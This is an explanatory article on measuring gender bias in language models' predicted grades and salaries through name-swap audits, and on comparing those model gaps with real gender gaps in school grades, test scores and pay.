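# Do language models' gender biases in predicted grades and wages mirror or reverse real gender gaps?

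## How a model's gender gap is compared with a real one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will estimate a student's exam mark or a worker's pay from almost no information. The estimate often changes when a woman's name replaces a man's, and researchers study these changes as a form of gender bias. Women and men also differ, on average, in school results and pay, so the model's gap may match the real one, shrink it, exaggerate it or reverse it.

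A model's gender bias can favour girls on one measure and boys on another. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) gave 45,000 names to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which predicted higher school maths scores for girls than for boys but suggested paying girls less. A general bias for or against girls would have moved both figures in the same direction. Interpreting these results therefore requires a way to compare the model's gender gaps with real ones.

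### Why a name is enough to get a number

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is to follow a given text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous collection of writing. At this stage it is a base model, which can only continue text. Given "Emily Walker's score on the maths test was", it will continue with a number, whether or not Emily Walker exists, because numbers follow sentences like that in the writing it was built from.

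heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international expert review, describes post-training as refinement for specific tasks after the main training. It makes the model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, which usually includes avoiding openly prejudiced replies. A grade or wage predicted by a chatbot therefore reflects both the main training and post-training.

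A name can change a model's prediction because names appear in the training text alongside other words, such as pronouns, jobs and school subjects. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) relies on this by using the 25 most common female and 25 most common male names in US census data. Such names probably appear in the training text often enough for a model to associate each with a gender.

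### Inside a name-swap audit

The standard test is adapted from labour economics, where researchers have long sent employers matching job applications under different names. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applications with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In the language-model version, called a name-swap audit, researchers send a model the same prompt many times and change only the name or another gender cue, such as a pronoun or title.

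The auditor starts with a prompt template, which is a question with a blank for the name. In the simplest version, the name is the only information the model gets about the person. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used full résumés instead. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection and turned each into twelve applications, one with a woman's name and one with a man's name for each of six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve listed the same jobs, schooling and skills. They used at least 670 different full names per group so that no single name represented a whole group.

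Models usually pick each next word partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so the same prompt can return a salary of $71,000 once and $74,000 the next time. Auditors therefore repeat each prompt, or spread the test over many names and résumés, until the random variation averages out. Keita and colleagues planned 1,490,400 requests to five models. They also repeated some prompts unchanged to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

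Keita and colleagues used fixed rules to convert the text replies into figures. They recorded a single annual dollar amount as given, replaced a range such as "$85,000–$95,000" with its midpoint, and left refusals and open-ended replies such as "at least $70,000" blank. They then compared the male and female versions of each résumé and averaged the differences. Pairing matters because pay varies so much between jobs that a few chief executives' résumés would dominate the result if an audit pooled all the replies.

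Where several things vary at once, a regression does the averaging. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo modelled each answer as depending on gender, ethnicity and the combination of the two, roughly as follows:

answer = a + b × female + c × ethnicity + d × (female × ethnicity) + error

Here "female" is 1 for a girl's name and 0 for a boy's. b is the girls' average minus the boys' average in the baseline ethnic group, and d is how much another group's gap differs from b. The uncertainty in these numbers was estimated by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random and refitting the equation 1,000 times, then looking at the spread of the results.

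These comparisons are only as good as the cue used to signal gender. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Gender had the strongest influence on the choices, but the age, popularity and racial associations of the names also mattered, so an audit that compares Ethel with Jayden partly measures the effect of age. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, varied the cue over 14.8 million prompts. Some prompts carried a note with the user's first name, some stated the user's race or gender, and some included an earlier conversation. For race, the main focus of their analysis, changing the type of cue altered the pattern of answers more than changing the group did, and they report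 similar results for gender. A gap found with names may therefore not appear when the user states their gender.

### Two gaps and five outcomes

The model gap is the model's average answer for women or girls minus its average for men or boys, as a percentage of the male average:

model gap = 100 × (female average − male average) ÷ male average

The observed gap applies the same calculation to real students or workers. A negative figure means women get less. Studies calculate gaps differently, so their results often need converting before they can be compared. For instance, Keita and colleagues found estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, but they divided by the female average. Under the definition used here, the model gap ranges from −0.97% to −2.74%.

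Dividing one gap by the other gives a single number:

ratio = model gap ÷ observed gap

Five outcomes are possible. The last column of the table gives an example of each for an observed gap of −10%.

| Outcome | Ratio | Example of a model gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | close to 1 | −9.5% |
| Understate | clearly between 0 and 1 | −4% |
| Exaggerate | clearly above 1 | −18% |
| Flatten | close to 0 | −0.3% |
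| Reverse | clearly below 0 | +5% |

There is no agreed rule for how close a model's gap must be to the real one to count as matching it. Statistical significance is a poor guide, because an audit with a million requests can detect a gap of a fraction of a percent, which still counts as practically no gap when the real one is 10%.

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for this scheme. It compared profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, invented by four models, with official labour statistics, and sorted the results into five patterns: reality, stereotype exaggeration, stereotype reduction, overrepresentation and underrepresentation. Most of the study concerns who appears in each job, but the profiles also included salaries, which show a case of flattening. In the occupations with usable data, men actually out-earned women by a median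 of $7,592 a year, but the median difference was $0 in three of the four models.

Suppose that in some country male land surveyors earn $60,000 on average and female land surveyors $54,000. The observed gap is −$6,000 ÷ $60,000, or −10%. An auditor asks a model what a land surveyor there earns, using 100 women's names and 100 men's names, and gets averages of $67,200 and $70,000. The model gap is −$2,800 ÷ $70,000, or −4%. The ratio of the model gap to the observed gap is 0.4, so the model understates the gap. It also overestimates men's pay by $10,000 and women's by $13,200. The ratio doesn't measure these errors, so a model could match the observed gap exactly and still be badly wrong about what surveyors earn.

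The ratio of the model gap to the real gap is unreliable when the real gap is tiny. If boys average 500 points on a maths test and girls 499, the observed gap is −0.2%. A model gap of +1% then gives a ratio of −5, and a model gap of −1% gives a ratio of +5. Both ratios look dramatic, though no teacher would notice a one-point difference. Another sample of pupils might easily have put the girls at 501, which would flip the sign of the ratio without any change in the model. A small error in the observed gap shifts the ratio by roughly that error times the model gap, divided by the square of the observed gap, so halving the observed gap quadruples the shift. If the observed gap is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. In such cases it is better to subtract the real gap from the model gap, which gives differences of +1.2 and −0.8 percentage points for the two model gaps above.

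Percentage gaps in test scores are also hard to interpret, because the zero point of a test scale is often arbitrary. A five-point gap is 1% on a scale centred on 500, but subtracting 400 points from every score would make it 5%. The model's answers and the real results have to be on the same scale before their percentage gaps can be compared.

### Matching the real figure to the prompt

A model's gap can usually be compared with more than one observed gap. For pay, the raw gap compares all women with all men in a group, and the adjusted gap compares women and men with the same recorded characteristics, such as occupation, hours and experience. The right comparison depends on how much information about the person the prompt includes.

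Imagine a perfect forecaster who sees only a name. The best available guess for a woman is the average pay of all women in the population that the prompt describes, whatever their jobs and hours, and likewise for a man. The forecaster's two guesses differ by the raw gap. Now hand over a full résumé. The best guess becomes the average for women with that résumé, set against the average for men with the same one, and the difference is the adjusted gap. Writing E for an average and x for the contents of the résumé:

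- name only: E(pay | woman) − E(pay | man), the raw gap
- full résumé: E(pay | woman, x) − E(pay | man, x), averaged over résumés, the adjusted gap

The matching rule is to use the raw gap for name-only prompts and the adjusted gap for résumé prompts. Using the wrong gap can change the conclusion. Suppose the adjusted gap is −3% among surveyors with the same experience, hours and type of employer. The model's gap of −4% in the name-only audit is 0.4 times the raw gap of −10%, so the model understates the raw gap. Dividing by the adjusted gap instead would give a ratio of 1.33 and make the model appear to exaggerate.

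Gerszberg and colleagues showed seven models identical résumés under different names and asked for a pay offer. The largest gap was for consulting jobs, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, that model's gap was under 3 cents. They described the model's gap as notably smaller than the one among full-time US workers, where women earn 84 cents for every dollar men earn. But the 84-cent figure is a raw one that covers women and men with different occupations and careers, while the prompts held careers constant. The comparison may therefore make the models look less biased than they are. A real gap adjusted for occupation and career would have been a fairer comparison.

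Many prompts give more than a name but less than a full career. If a prompt names only an occupation, as in the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, the model's gap should be compared with the raw gap within that occupation. Telling a model to ignore information does not remove it from the prompt. In one condition, Keita and colleagues told their models to estimate a salary "based on the name only" but still supplied the entire résumé, so the result should not be compared with a raw gap. They read it as a stress test of sensitivity to names. In their main comparison, the male and female versions also carried different descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A smaller follow-up varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and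 three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

Even a good adjusted gap is only roughly comparable to the gap in a model's predictions from résumés. Statisticians adjust for what surveys record, such as weekly hours, but a résumé may omit those hours and list skills that no survey covers.

Teachers' grades, standardised tests and competitions produce different gender gaps, so a model's predictions of teachers' grades should be compared with real teachers' grades.

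### Predicting, recommending, advising and choosing

So far the model's number has been a forecast, but in many audits the model is asked for something else. Four requests in particular are often confused.

A prediction of what someone earns or will score can be checked against real outcomes, at least on average. Gerszberg and colleagues instead asked for a recommendation of what someone should be paid when they had the model play a hiring manager and answer "What is the total annual compensation that you offer?" Payroll records can't show such an offer to be true or false, and judging it generous, stingy or unequal requires a standard for what people ought to get.

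Advice is different because it serves the person asking. Tonneau and colleagues used prompts in which a job seeker describes a post and asks "What starting yearly salary should I ask for?" They argue that the answer should not depend on gender, since the prompt already supplies every legitimate reason for paying more or less. That argument works for advice but would fail for a forecast, because employers may pay a woman less than a man for the same post. Advice does include a forecast of what the employer will accept, but it also involves a judgment about how boldly to bargain, so a salary target can be cautious without being false.

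The fourth request is to choose between candidates, and these choices may not follow the same pattern as pay. Across the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested, women were 14.46% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job, even though most of the models offered them less money. Comparing candidates side by side also makes the result depend on the order in which they are listed, which is unrelated to gender. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models rank four candidates at a time and found that the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

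A model's answer about who should get a better outcome cannot be used as its prediction of who will, because some models answer the two questions differently. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications, and asked both who was likely to get the better outcome and who should get it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the pair equally more often when deciding than when predicting, by 55 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 14 points in the opposite direction, but close to zero once the researchers dropped an instruction to pick one candidate. The pairs usually differed in race or class as well as gender, so these figures do not isolate a gender effect.

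Many tests don't specify whether they are about the world as it is or the world as it should be. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of test descriptive and the second normative, and add a category for prompts that specify neither, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as". More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed included tests in this added category. Wage prompts have the same problem. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo label their wage results "predicted" in a table but describe them in the text as what the model suggests paying.

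The five outcomes also apply to recommendations, advice and choices, but they mean less there because neither mirroring nor reversing the real gap is a factual error. If employers followed a pay recommendation that mirrors the observed gap, the gap would remain, whereas following one that reverses it would push pay in the opposite direction.

### Why an accurate prediction can still be unfair

Even for a plain forecast, accuracy does not determine fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* says that an algorithm can do its task well or badly, but that it is unclear what would make it fair.

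A model can get the average pay of men and women right and still be wrong about many individuals. If the surveyors' pay follows a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of $15,000, a woman picked at random out-earns a man picked at random about 39% of the time. A model that predicts $54,000 for every woman and $60,000 for every man would match both averages exactly, but it would wrongly predict higher pay for the man in all of those pairs.

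A second difficulty would remain even if the spread were small. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found that models suggested lower salary targets to women and steered them towards flexible hours and parental leave. They argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes is statistical discrimination, whether or not the average is correct, so it is no defence that the models are only predicting what women, on average, want from a job. They add that past working conditions helped form those preferences, so advice based on them can help perpetuate those conditions.

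US law reached a similar position long before language models. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles's water and power department could not make female employees pay more into their pension fund than men, even though women live longer on average and so draw pensions for longer. The Court reasoned that the statute protected individuals, and that a true generalisation about women was not enough to justify charging a particular woman more.

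Philosophers and computer scientists have a stricter standard called counterfactual fairness. As *Fairness and Machine Fairness* defines it, a decision based on a prediction is fair only if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. A name-swap audit checks a narrow version of this, because it changes only the name, while a woman who had grown up as a man might also have had a different education and career. Even the narrow version conflicts with accuracy wherever an adjusted gap exists, because a model that forecasts the gap correctly gives different answers for two résumés that differ only in the name.

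Some would resolve the conflict by requiring models to always give the same answers for men and women. Wang and colleagues object that ignoring group differences is itself a failing in many settings, because it hides real disadvantage. An economist simulating a workforce, for example, needs a model that reproduces the pay gap, and a model that shrinks or removes the gap is inaccurate. But if an employer used a model that reproduces the gap to decide what to offer a woman starting as a surveyor, the offer would pass the gap on to her.

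## Observed gender gaps in school achievement and pay

Girls get better school grades than boys in most subjects, including maths. But boys score slightly higher on most large maths tests, and they far outnumber girls at the top of maths competitions. Women earn less than men on nearly every measure, though the size of the gap varies. In the United States the gap is about 19% for annual earnings and about 8% for hourly pay among workers with similar jobs and experience. In the figures below, a plus sign means that girls or women are ahead.

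### Teachers' grades

O'Dea, Lagisz and colleagues (2018), in *Gender differences in individual variation in academic grades*, pooled 227 studies of school and university grades, covering 820,158 female and 826,629 male students. For each comparison, they divided the female average by the male average and took the natural logarithm. These logarithms averaged 0.061 across studies, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.063. Female students' grades were therefore 6.3% higher than the male average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.3% to 7.3%.

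Among school pupils, girls' lead in grades was 7.8% in languages, humanities and social science, but only 3.1% in maths and science. Daniel and Susan Voyer, whose 2014 meta-analysis O'Dea's team extended, looked at maths separately and found an even smaller lead there. They measured each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' marks spread around the average. Girls led by about 0.23 standard deviations overall, 0.37 in language courses and 0.07 in maths. If marks follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.07 means a randomly chosen girl has a better maths grade than a randomly chosen boy about 52% of the time.

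Girls' grades also vary less than boys'. O'Dea and colleagues found 10.8% less variation among female students, but they measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the average, so girls' higher average accounts for part of the difference. Combining this result with their difference in averages suggests that the standard deviation itself is only about 5% smaller for girls.

The study tested the variability hypothesis, the idea that men dominate science and engineering because more boys than girls sit at the extremes of ability. If so, the difference between the spread of boys' and girls' grades should be largest in maths and science, but it was smaller there (7.6%) than in other subjects (13.3%). In simulated grade distributions for maths and science, the boys' and girls' curves overlapped by 94%, and the top tenth of the class held equal numbers of girls and boys. Grades are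 poorly suited to studying the very best pupils, however, because a scale that stops at A can't separate the top 1% from the top 0.1%.

North American studies supplied 70% of the comparisons. The school data run from 1931 to 2013, but their age is less of a concern because girls' lead did not change noticeably over that period. Grading scales are a bigger concern because percentage gaps depend on the scale, and the 6.3% figure averages across several scales.

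### Standardised tests

The best-known international test is PISA, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science. According to the OECD, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in the 2025 round. The gender gaps below, from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, are in points and averaged over the OECD countries. The outer columns compare the weakest girls and boys (the 10th percentile of each sex) and the strongest (the 90th).

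| Subject | Weakest students | All students | Strongest students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | +40 | +30 | +19 |
| Maths | −3 | −13 | −24 |
| Science | +12 | +1 | −10 |

Girls and boys do equally well in science on average, but boys' scores vary more, so the lowest-scoring girls do better than the lowest-scoring boys, and the highest-scoring boys do better than the highest-scoring girls. Boys' scores also vary more in reading, where girls lead on average, and in maths, where boys do. In maths, about 10% of boys and 6% of girls reached the top two levels, while 33% of boys and 36% of girls fell short of the basic level. The observed gap that applies to a prompt describing a brilliant pupil therefore differs from the one that applies to a prompt giving only a name.

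The average student scored 461 points in reading and 463 in maths. Assuming equal numbers of girls and boys, the girls' average was about 6.7% higher than the boys' in reading and 2.8% lower in maths. These percentages apply only to predictions of PISA scores, while gaps in standard deviations are easier to compare across tests. The PISA scale originally had a standard deviation of 100 points, so the reading gap is roughly 0.3 standard deviations and the maths gap roughly 0.13. The OECD also estimates that 15-year-olds gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, which would make boys' lead in maths equal to about eight months, though it warns against applying this estimate mechanically.

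The real gap also depends on the country named in the prompt. In science, boys led in 17 countries and economies, girls led in 35, and in the other 37 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In reading, girls led everywhere except Kenya, Zambia and Rwanda. Between 2022 and 2025, boys' lead in maths grew by four points on average across the OECD, and girls' lead in reading grew by five.

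The PISA 2025 results for the United States are not very reliable. Only 4,625 students in 144 schools took part, response rates fell below the required minimum, and the OECD could not rule out bias. In the previous round, in 2022, the American gender gaps in reading and maths were not measurably different from the OECD average, according to NCES, the federal education statistics agency.

National tests give a better picture, and they show girls' scores falling. In science, boys and girls scored virtually the same in 2019 on the main test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), as Fortune (2025) reported, but girls' scores then fell more than boys'. By 2024 boys were 2 points ahead, according to K-12 Dive. The scale runs from 0 to 300 with an average near 150, so girls scored about 1% lower than boys. In maths for the final year of high school, average scores fell for both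 sexes between 2019 and 2024. NAEP's *Performance by Student Groups* records declines for girls at every published percentile except the 90th.

Boys have also regained a lead in maths among younger pupils. Chalkbeat's *The gender gap in math is back* (2025) describes an analysis by the testing organisation NWEA, which found that boys in eighth grade (mostly aged 13 or 14) were ahead again after girls had roughly caught up before the pandemic. The lead reappeared on NAEP, the international test TIMSS and NWEA's assessment. The gap widened mostly between 2022 and 2024, after schools had reopened, so closures alone don't explain it well. Boys' lead was largest among strong students, while girls did better among the weakest. In an Associated Press analysis of state tests, Feathers, Lurye and Ma reported that boys outscored girls in maths in more than 87% of school districts across 33 states.

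Gender gaps in achievement appear early in school. In *Gender Gaps in the Early Grades*, Kuhfeld and Burchinal (2025) followed about 12 million American children in some 22,000 schools. In maths, girls who started kindergarten in 2016 were 0.08 standard deviations ahead of boys, but girls in the most recent intakes had no lead. By the end of fifth grade, at about age 11, boys were 0.13 standard deviations ahead, similar to the gap in PISA, which tests students about four years older. In reading, girls led by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations throughout.

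### Maths competitions

Competitions have the widest gap of the three measures of achievement, and it favours boys. In a 2010 paper, Glenn Ellison and Ashley Swanson studied the American Mathematics Competitions, multiple-choice contests that thousands of American high schools offer. They found a large gender gap that widened sharply at levels of achievement too high for ordinary tests to measure. The highest-scoring girls came from a very small set of elite schools. They took this as a sign that most girls who could reach that level never do, because few schools develop their talent.

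A modest gap in average scores can become a large one among top scorers for purely statistical reasons. Suppose that boys' average is 0.13 standard deviations above girls' and that boys' scores have a 10% larger standard deviation. Above a cutoff just over one standard deviation higher than the girls' average, there are about 1.4 boys for every girl. The ratio rises to 2.5 above a cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations, and to nearly five above 3.5. These assumptions are illustrative, and small changes to them shift the last figure a lot. Tests designed to separate exceptional children show a similar imbalance. O'Dea and colleagues cite work on seventh graders that found about four boys for every girl among the top scorers.

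The arithmetic doesn't account for who enters and who stops competing. In later work, first circulated in 2018, Ellison and Swanson followed contestants from year to year. The gender gap already existed in ninth grade and grew through high school, mainly because fewer girls made the big improvements needed to climb the rankings. They also compared students who narrowly missed qualifying for the next round with those who narrowly qualified. Some of those who missed stopped competing, girls more often than boys.

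Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund argued in 2010 that girls and boys respond differently to competitive pressure, so contest results can exaggerate boys' advantage in mathematical skill. That would be a reason not to treat contest scores as a measure of skill, but they are still a valid benchmark for a model's predictions of those scores.

These competition figures are not a reliable measure of the gender gap among ordinary pupils, because entrants choose to take part or are chosen by their teachers. When few girls enter a contest, those who do may differ more from the average girl than male entrants differ from the average boy.

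### Why grades and tests can disagree

In maths, girls lead boys by about 0.07 standard deviations in grades but trail them by about 0.13 in tests. The two gaps differ by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so a small systematic difference between grades and tests is enough to reverse which sex is ahead.

In a supplementary analysis of international test scores for 15-year-olds, O'Dea and colleagues found that girls' scores were less spread out than boys' in every subject, as girls' grades are. Grades and tests differed in how girls' and boys' averages compared. An explanation therefore has to identify something that raises girls' grades, or lowers their test scores, across the whole class.

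Behaviour may help to explain why girls do better, relative to boys, in grades than on tests. A grade usually reflects months of homework, coursework and attendance, and often effort and conduct, whereas a test measures a couple of hours' work. In a 2006 study of American eighth graders, Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman found that girls were more self-disciplined than boys, and that this helped to explain their better grades. Tests also tend to include problems the class has not covered. O'Dea's team mention the conjecture that girls do less well on such problems, but treat the cause as unsettled.

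Teachers' marking may also favour one sex, but the evidence conflicts. The economist Camille Terrier compared French middle-school pupils' maths marks from their own teachers with their scores on tests that examiners marked without seeing names. Girls did better when their own teacher marked them, which suggests that teachers favoured them. Chalkbeat cites American research in which teachers judged girls' maths mistakes more harshly than boys' and more often attributed them to a lack of ability. Both findings could be right, because a teacher marking a whole term's work may reward pupils for being attentive and still judge a girl's wrong answer more harshly. However, girls get higher maths grades than boys, which suggests that harsh judgment of mistakes is not the main influence on grades.

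The last explanation is that the students who take a test may not represent all students. PISA uses a sample meant to represent 15-year-olds in school, but many tests do not. More girls than boys take the SAT, the American university entrance test, so the girls who take it probably include more middling students, which lowers girls' average score. University students are also a selected group, which is why O'Dea's team left out university grades when comparing subjects.

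The correct direction of a model's predicted gender gap depends on how the question is worded. To match the real gaps, a model should predict a slightly higher result for Emily than for Jack when asked "What grade did Emily get in maths?", but a slightly lower one when asked "What did Emily score on the PISA maths test?" The correct direction is unclear for "What is Emily's maths score?", which could refer to a school grade or a test score.

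### Raw pay gaps

Women earn less than men despite getting higher grades in school. According to the US Census Bureau, women who worked full time all year in 2024 had median earnings of $57,520, compared with $71,090 for men, a raw gap of −19.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports median weekly earnings for full-time workers, which in 2023 were $1,005 for women and $1,202 for men, a gap of −16.4%. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, compares average hourly pay and includes part-time workers. By that measure, the EU gap in 2023 was −12.0%, ranging from −19% in Latvia to about +1% in Luxembourg.

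These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Men in full-time jobs work longer hours on average, which raises their annual and weekly earnings but not necessarily their hourly rate. Annual earnings also include more bonus pay. A model's salary predictions should therefore be compared with real annual earnings, and its hourly wage predictions with real hourly wages. The benchmark's year also matters, since by the Census measure women earned 84% of what men earned in 2022 and 81% in 2024. Much of what a model learned about pay may come from older texts, written when the gap was even wider.

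In *A Grand Gender Convergence* (2014), the economist Claudia Goldin calculated that giving women and men equal pay within each occupation would shrink the American gender pay gap far more than giving them the same mix of occupations. She linked the gaps within occupations to hours. In fields such as law and finance, someone who works 60 hours a week at the client's convenience earns far more than twice as much as someone who works 30 predictable hours a week, and men hold more of the long-hours jobs.

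A pay gap can appear even when the pay formula ignores gender. Cody Cook, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States, whose fares all came from the same formula. Men earned about 7% more per hour, a gap of −6.5% as a share of men's pay. The researchers could explain the whole gap by drivers' experience on the platform, where they drove and how fast they drove.

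### How statisticians compute an adjusted gap

Take again the imaginary surveyors whose men average $60,000 and whose women average $54,000. Suppose they differ in experience, as follows.

| | Share of men | Men's pay | Share of women | Women's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 30% | $46,000 | 50% | $45,000 |
| Senior | 70% | $66,000 | 50% | $63,000 |
| All | | $60,000 | | $54,000 |

The statistician first calculates what women would earn if employers paid them like men with the same experience. Half would get $46,000 and half $66,000, for an average of $56,000. This is $4,000 below the men's average. That shortfall is the explained part of the gap, and it comes entirely from women being more junior. Women's actual average is another $2,000 lower. This unexplained part is the adjusted gap, which is −3.6% as a share of the $56,000.

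Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, write the same split in general form. Let x stand for a worker's characteristics, W(x) for women's average pay given those characteristics and M(x) for men's:

- unexplained part = average of W(x) − M(x), taken over the women
- explained part = average of M(x) over the women − average of M(x) over the men

The two parts add up to the raw gap. Averaging over women is a convention. Averaging the surveyors' gaps over the men instead changes the unexplained part from −$2,000 to −$2,400, because more of the men are senior and the gap is wider among senior staff. Similarly, the average gap in a name-swap audit on résumés depends on which résumés the auditor picked.

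A table is enough for two levels of experience, but real workers differ in dozens of ways, and few groups contain both women and men who match on all of them. Economists therefore estimate M(x) with a regression. They fit an equation to men's pay, usually its logarithm, using inputs such as years of schooling, experience and occupation. Then they put each woman's characteristics into the equation to predict what a man with the same characteristics would earn. This method is called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after two economists who published it in 1973.

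*The Gender Wage Gap* (2017), by Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn, provides the standard American estimates. It uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same families for decades and records how long people have actually worked. In 2010, women working full-time earned about 79% as much per hour as men. Adjusting for education, experience, region and race raised the figure to only 82%. Adding occupation, industry and union membership raised it to about 92%, an adjusted gap of −8.4%.

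Blau and Kahn also attributed about a third of the raw gap to occupation, 18% to industry and 14% to experience. Women were by then better educated than men, and the raw gap would have been about 6% larger if they had had only men's level of schooling. All the measured characteristics together explained 62% of the gap, leaving 38% unexplained.

### Estimates from whole work histories

Blau and Kahn's controls summarize a career in a few numbers, so two women with fifteen years' experience look identical even if one worked without a break and the other changed field after four years at home. Vafa and colleagues point out that most studies sort jobs into just 20 to 30 broad categories, although finer lists have hundreds, and that earlier research found that the timing of work experience explains a substantial part of the pay gap. Full histories are hard to use because the number of possible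 histories grows exponentially with career length, and no survey has enough people to compare women and men with every one.

Their solution was a model called CAREER, which resembles a language model but predicts a worker's next occupation instead of the next word. It learned from the job sequences in 24 million online résumés, and in doing so it learned to summarise a career in a short list of numbers. Vafa's team then adapted it to predict pay in the same survey Blau and Kahn used.

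A summary of a worker's history can predict pay accurately and still leave out something that matters for the gap. For example, if it omits a two-year break from work, and such breaks are related both to pay and to being a woman, the estimate will be wrong because the statistician will count lower pay after a break as an unexplained difference between women and men. Omitting a detail related only to pay, or only to gender, would not cause this error. Vafa's team therefore trained the model to keep the details related to both, instead of training it only to predict pay well. They also restricted the sample to workers whose histories occur among both men and women, since the method compares women with men who have the same history.

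The adapted model predicted pay 10% to 15% better than standard econometric models, and full career histories consistently explained more of the pay gap than the usual variables. The adjusted gap between women and men with matching career histories is therefore smaller than estimates using conventional controls. This matters for the matching rule because a full résumé gives a language model much more information than "fifteen years' experience, business services". Blau and Kahn's −8.4% is probably too large a benchmark for a detailed résumé, so a model gap of −3% understates the real gap by less than 5.4 percentage points.

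### What the unexplained part shows about discrimination

Economists sometimes describe the unexplained part as an estimate of discrimination, but this estimate can be too high or too low. It is too high when the data omit a cause of the gap other than discrimination. In the Uber study, for example, a statistician without records of driving speed and location would have found an unexplained gap, even though a formula paid men and women identically for the same trip.

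The adjusted pay gap understates discrimination when discrimination has shaped the characteristics that the analysis adjusts for. If an employer refuses to promote a woman, an analysis that compares her only with men in the same job grade will count her lower pay as explained. The same happens if teachers steered her away from engineering and the analysis adjusts for occupation. An adjusted gap of zero therefore would not prove that women had been treated fairly. According to Vafa and colleagues, a large unexplained gap points to problems in bargaining or wage setting, while a large explained gap points to the paths that careers take.

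Experiments measure the employer's own decision more directly. In 2012 Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked 127 American science professors to assess an application for a laboratory manager's job. As in a name-swap audit, the applications were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer. The professors offered John an average of $30,238 and Jennifer $26,508, a gap of −12.3%. Differences in hours or career history can't explain this gap, but the study covered only one junior job and one invented applicant. In 2015 Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci found the opposite preference: professors choosing between equally strong candidates for tenure-track science posts favoured women by two to one. The two results may both hold, since the second study measured hiring and not pay, but together they show that there is no single figure for human bias that a model could match.

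### First jobs and student jobs

The pay gap varies considerably with age, so the benchmark for a model's predictions does too. Many prompts describe someone with little or no work experience, and the gap among such people is usually smaller than the national one. Marianne Bertrand, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz followed business graduates of the University of Chicago and found that women and men earned nearly the same at the start of their careers. About a decade later, the men earned far more, mostly because of differences in training, career breaks and weekly hours.

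Graduates in general vary more in their qualifications and jobs than business graduates from one elite university. In *Graduating to a Pay Gap* (2012), Christianne Corbett and Catherine Hill found that among Americans working full time one year after finishing their degrees in 2007–08, women earned 82% of what men earned. Much of that difference came from their fields of study and occupations, but a gap of about 7% remained after controlling for those and for hours, grades and other factors. The raw gap is therefore not necessarily small among recent graduates, and a model's predicted wages should show a smaller gap when the prompt names the degree subject than when it doesn't.

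There is little data on hourly pay in jobs held by school pupils and students. In *The Cost of Being a Girl* (2018), the sociologist Yasemin Besen-Cassino found little difference in pay between working girls and boys aged 12 and 13, but a gap in boys' favour by 14 or 15. Girls more often stayed in informal work such as babysitting, while boys moved into jobs with employers. If a shop or café pays all its young staff the legal minimum, it has no hourly gap among them. Among full-time workers aged 16 to 24, women's weekly earnings have been roughly 90% to 95% of men's in recent years, though most full-time workers of that age are not students. If a model's predicted wage is slightly lower for a schoolgirl than for a schoolboy, it probably matches the direction of the real gap, but no available figure is good enough to test the size.

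### The benchmarks together

The table gives each gap as a percentage of the male average where the data allow.

| Measure | Who is ahead | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grades, school and university, all subjects | Girls and women | +6.3% |
| School grades, maths and science | Girls | +3.1% |
| School grades, other subjects | Girls | +7.8% |
| PISA 2025 reading, OECD average | Girls | +30 points (about +6.7%) |
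| PISA 2025 maths, OECD average | Boys | −13 points (about −2.8%) |
| PISA 2025 science, OECD average | Nearly level | +1 point (about +0.2%) |
| US maths tests, end of fifth grade | Boys | −0.13 standard deviations |
| US national science test, 2024 | Boys | −2 points (about −1%) |
| American Mathematics Competitions | Boys | Widens sharply towards the top; no average suitable for ordinary pupils |
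| US annual earnings, full-time, 2024 | Men | −19.1% |
| US weekly earnings, full-time, 2023 | Men | −16.4% |
| EU hourly pay, 2023 | Men | −12.0% |
| US Uber drivers, hourly earnings | Men | −6.5% |
| US hourly pay, adjusted, 2010 | Men | −8.4%; smaller with full work histories |
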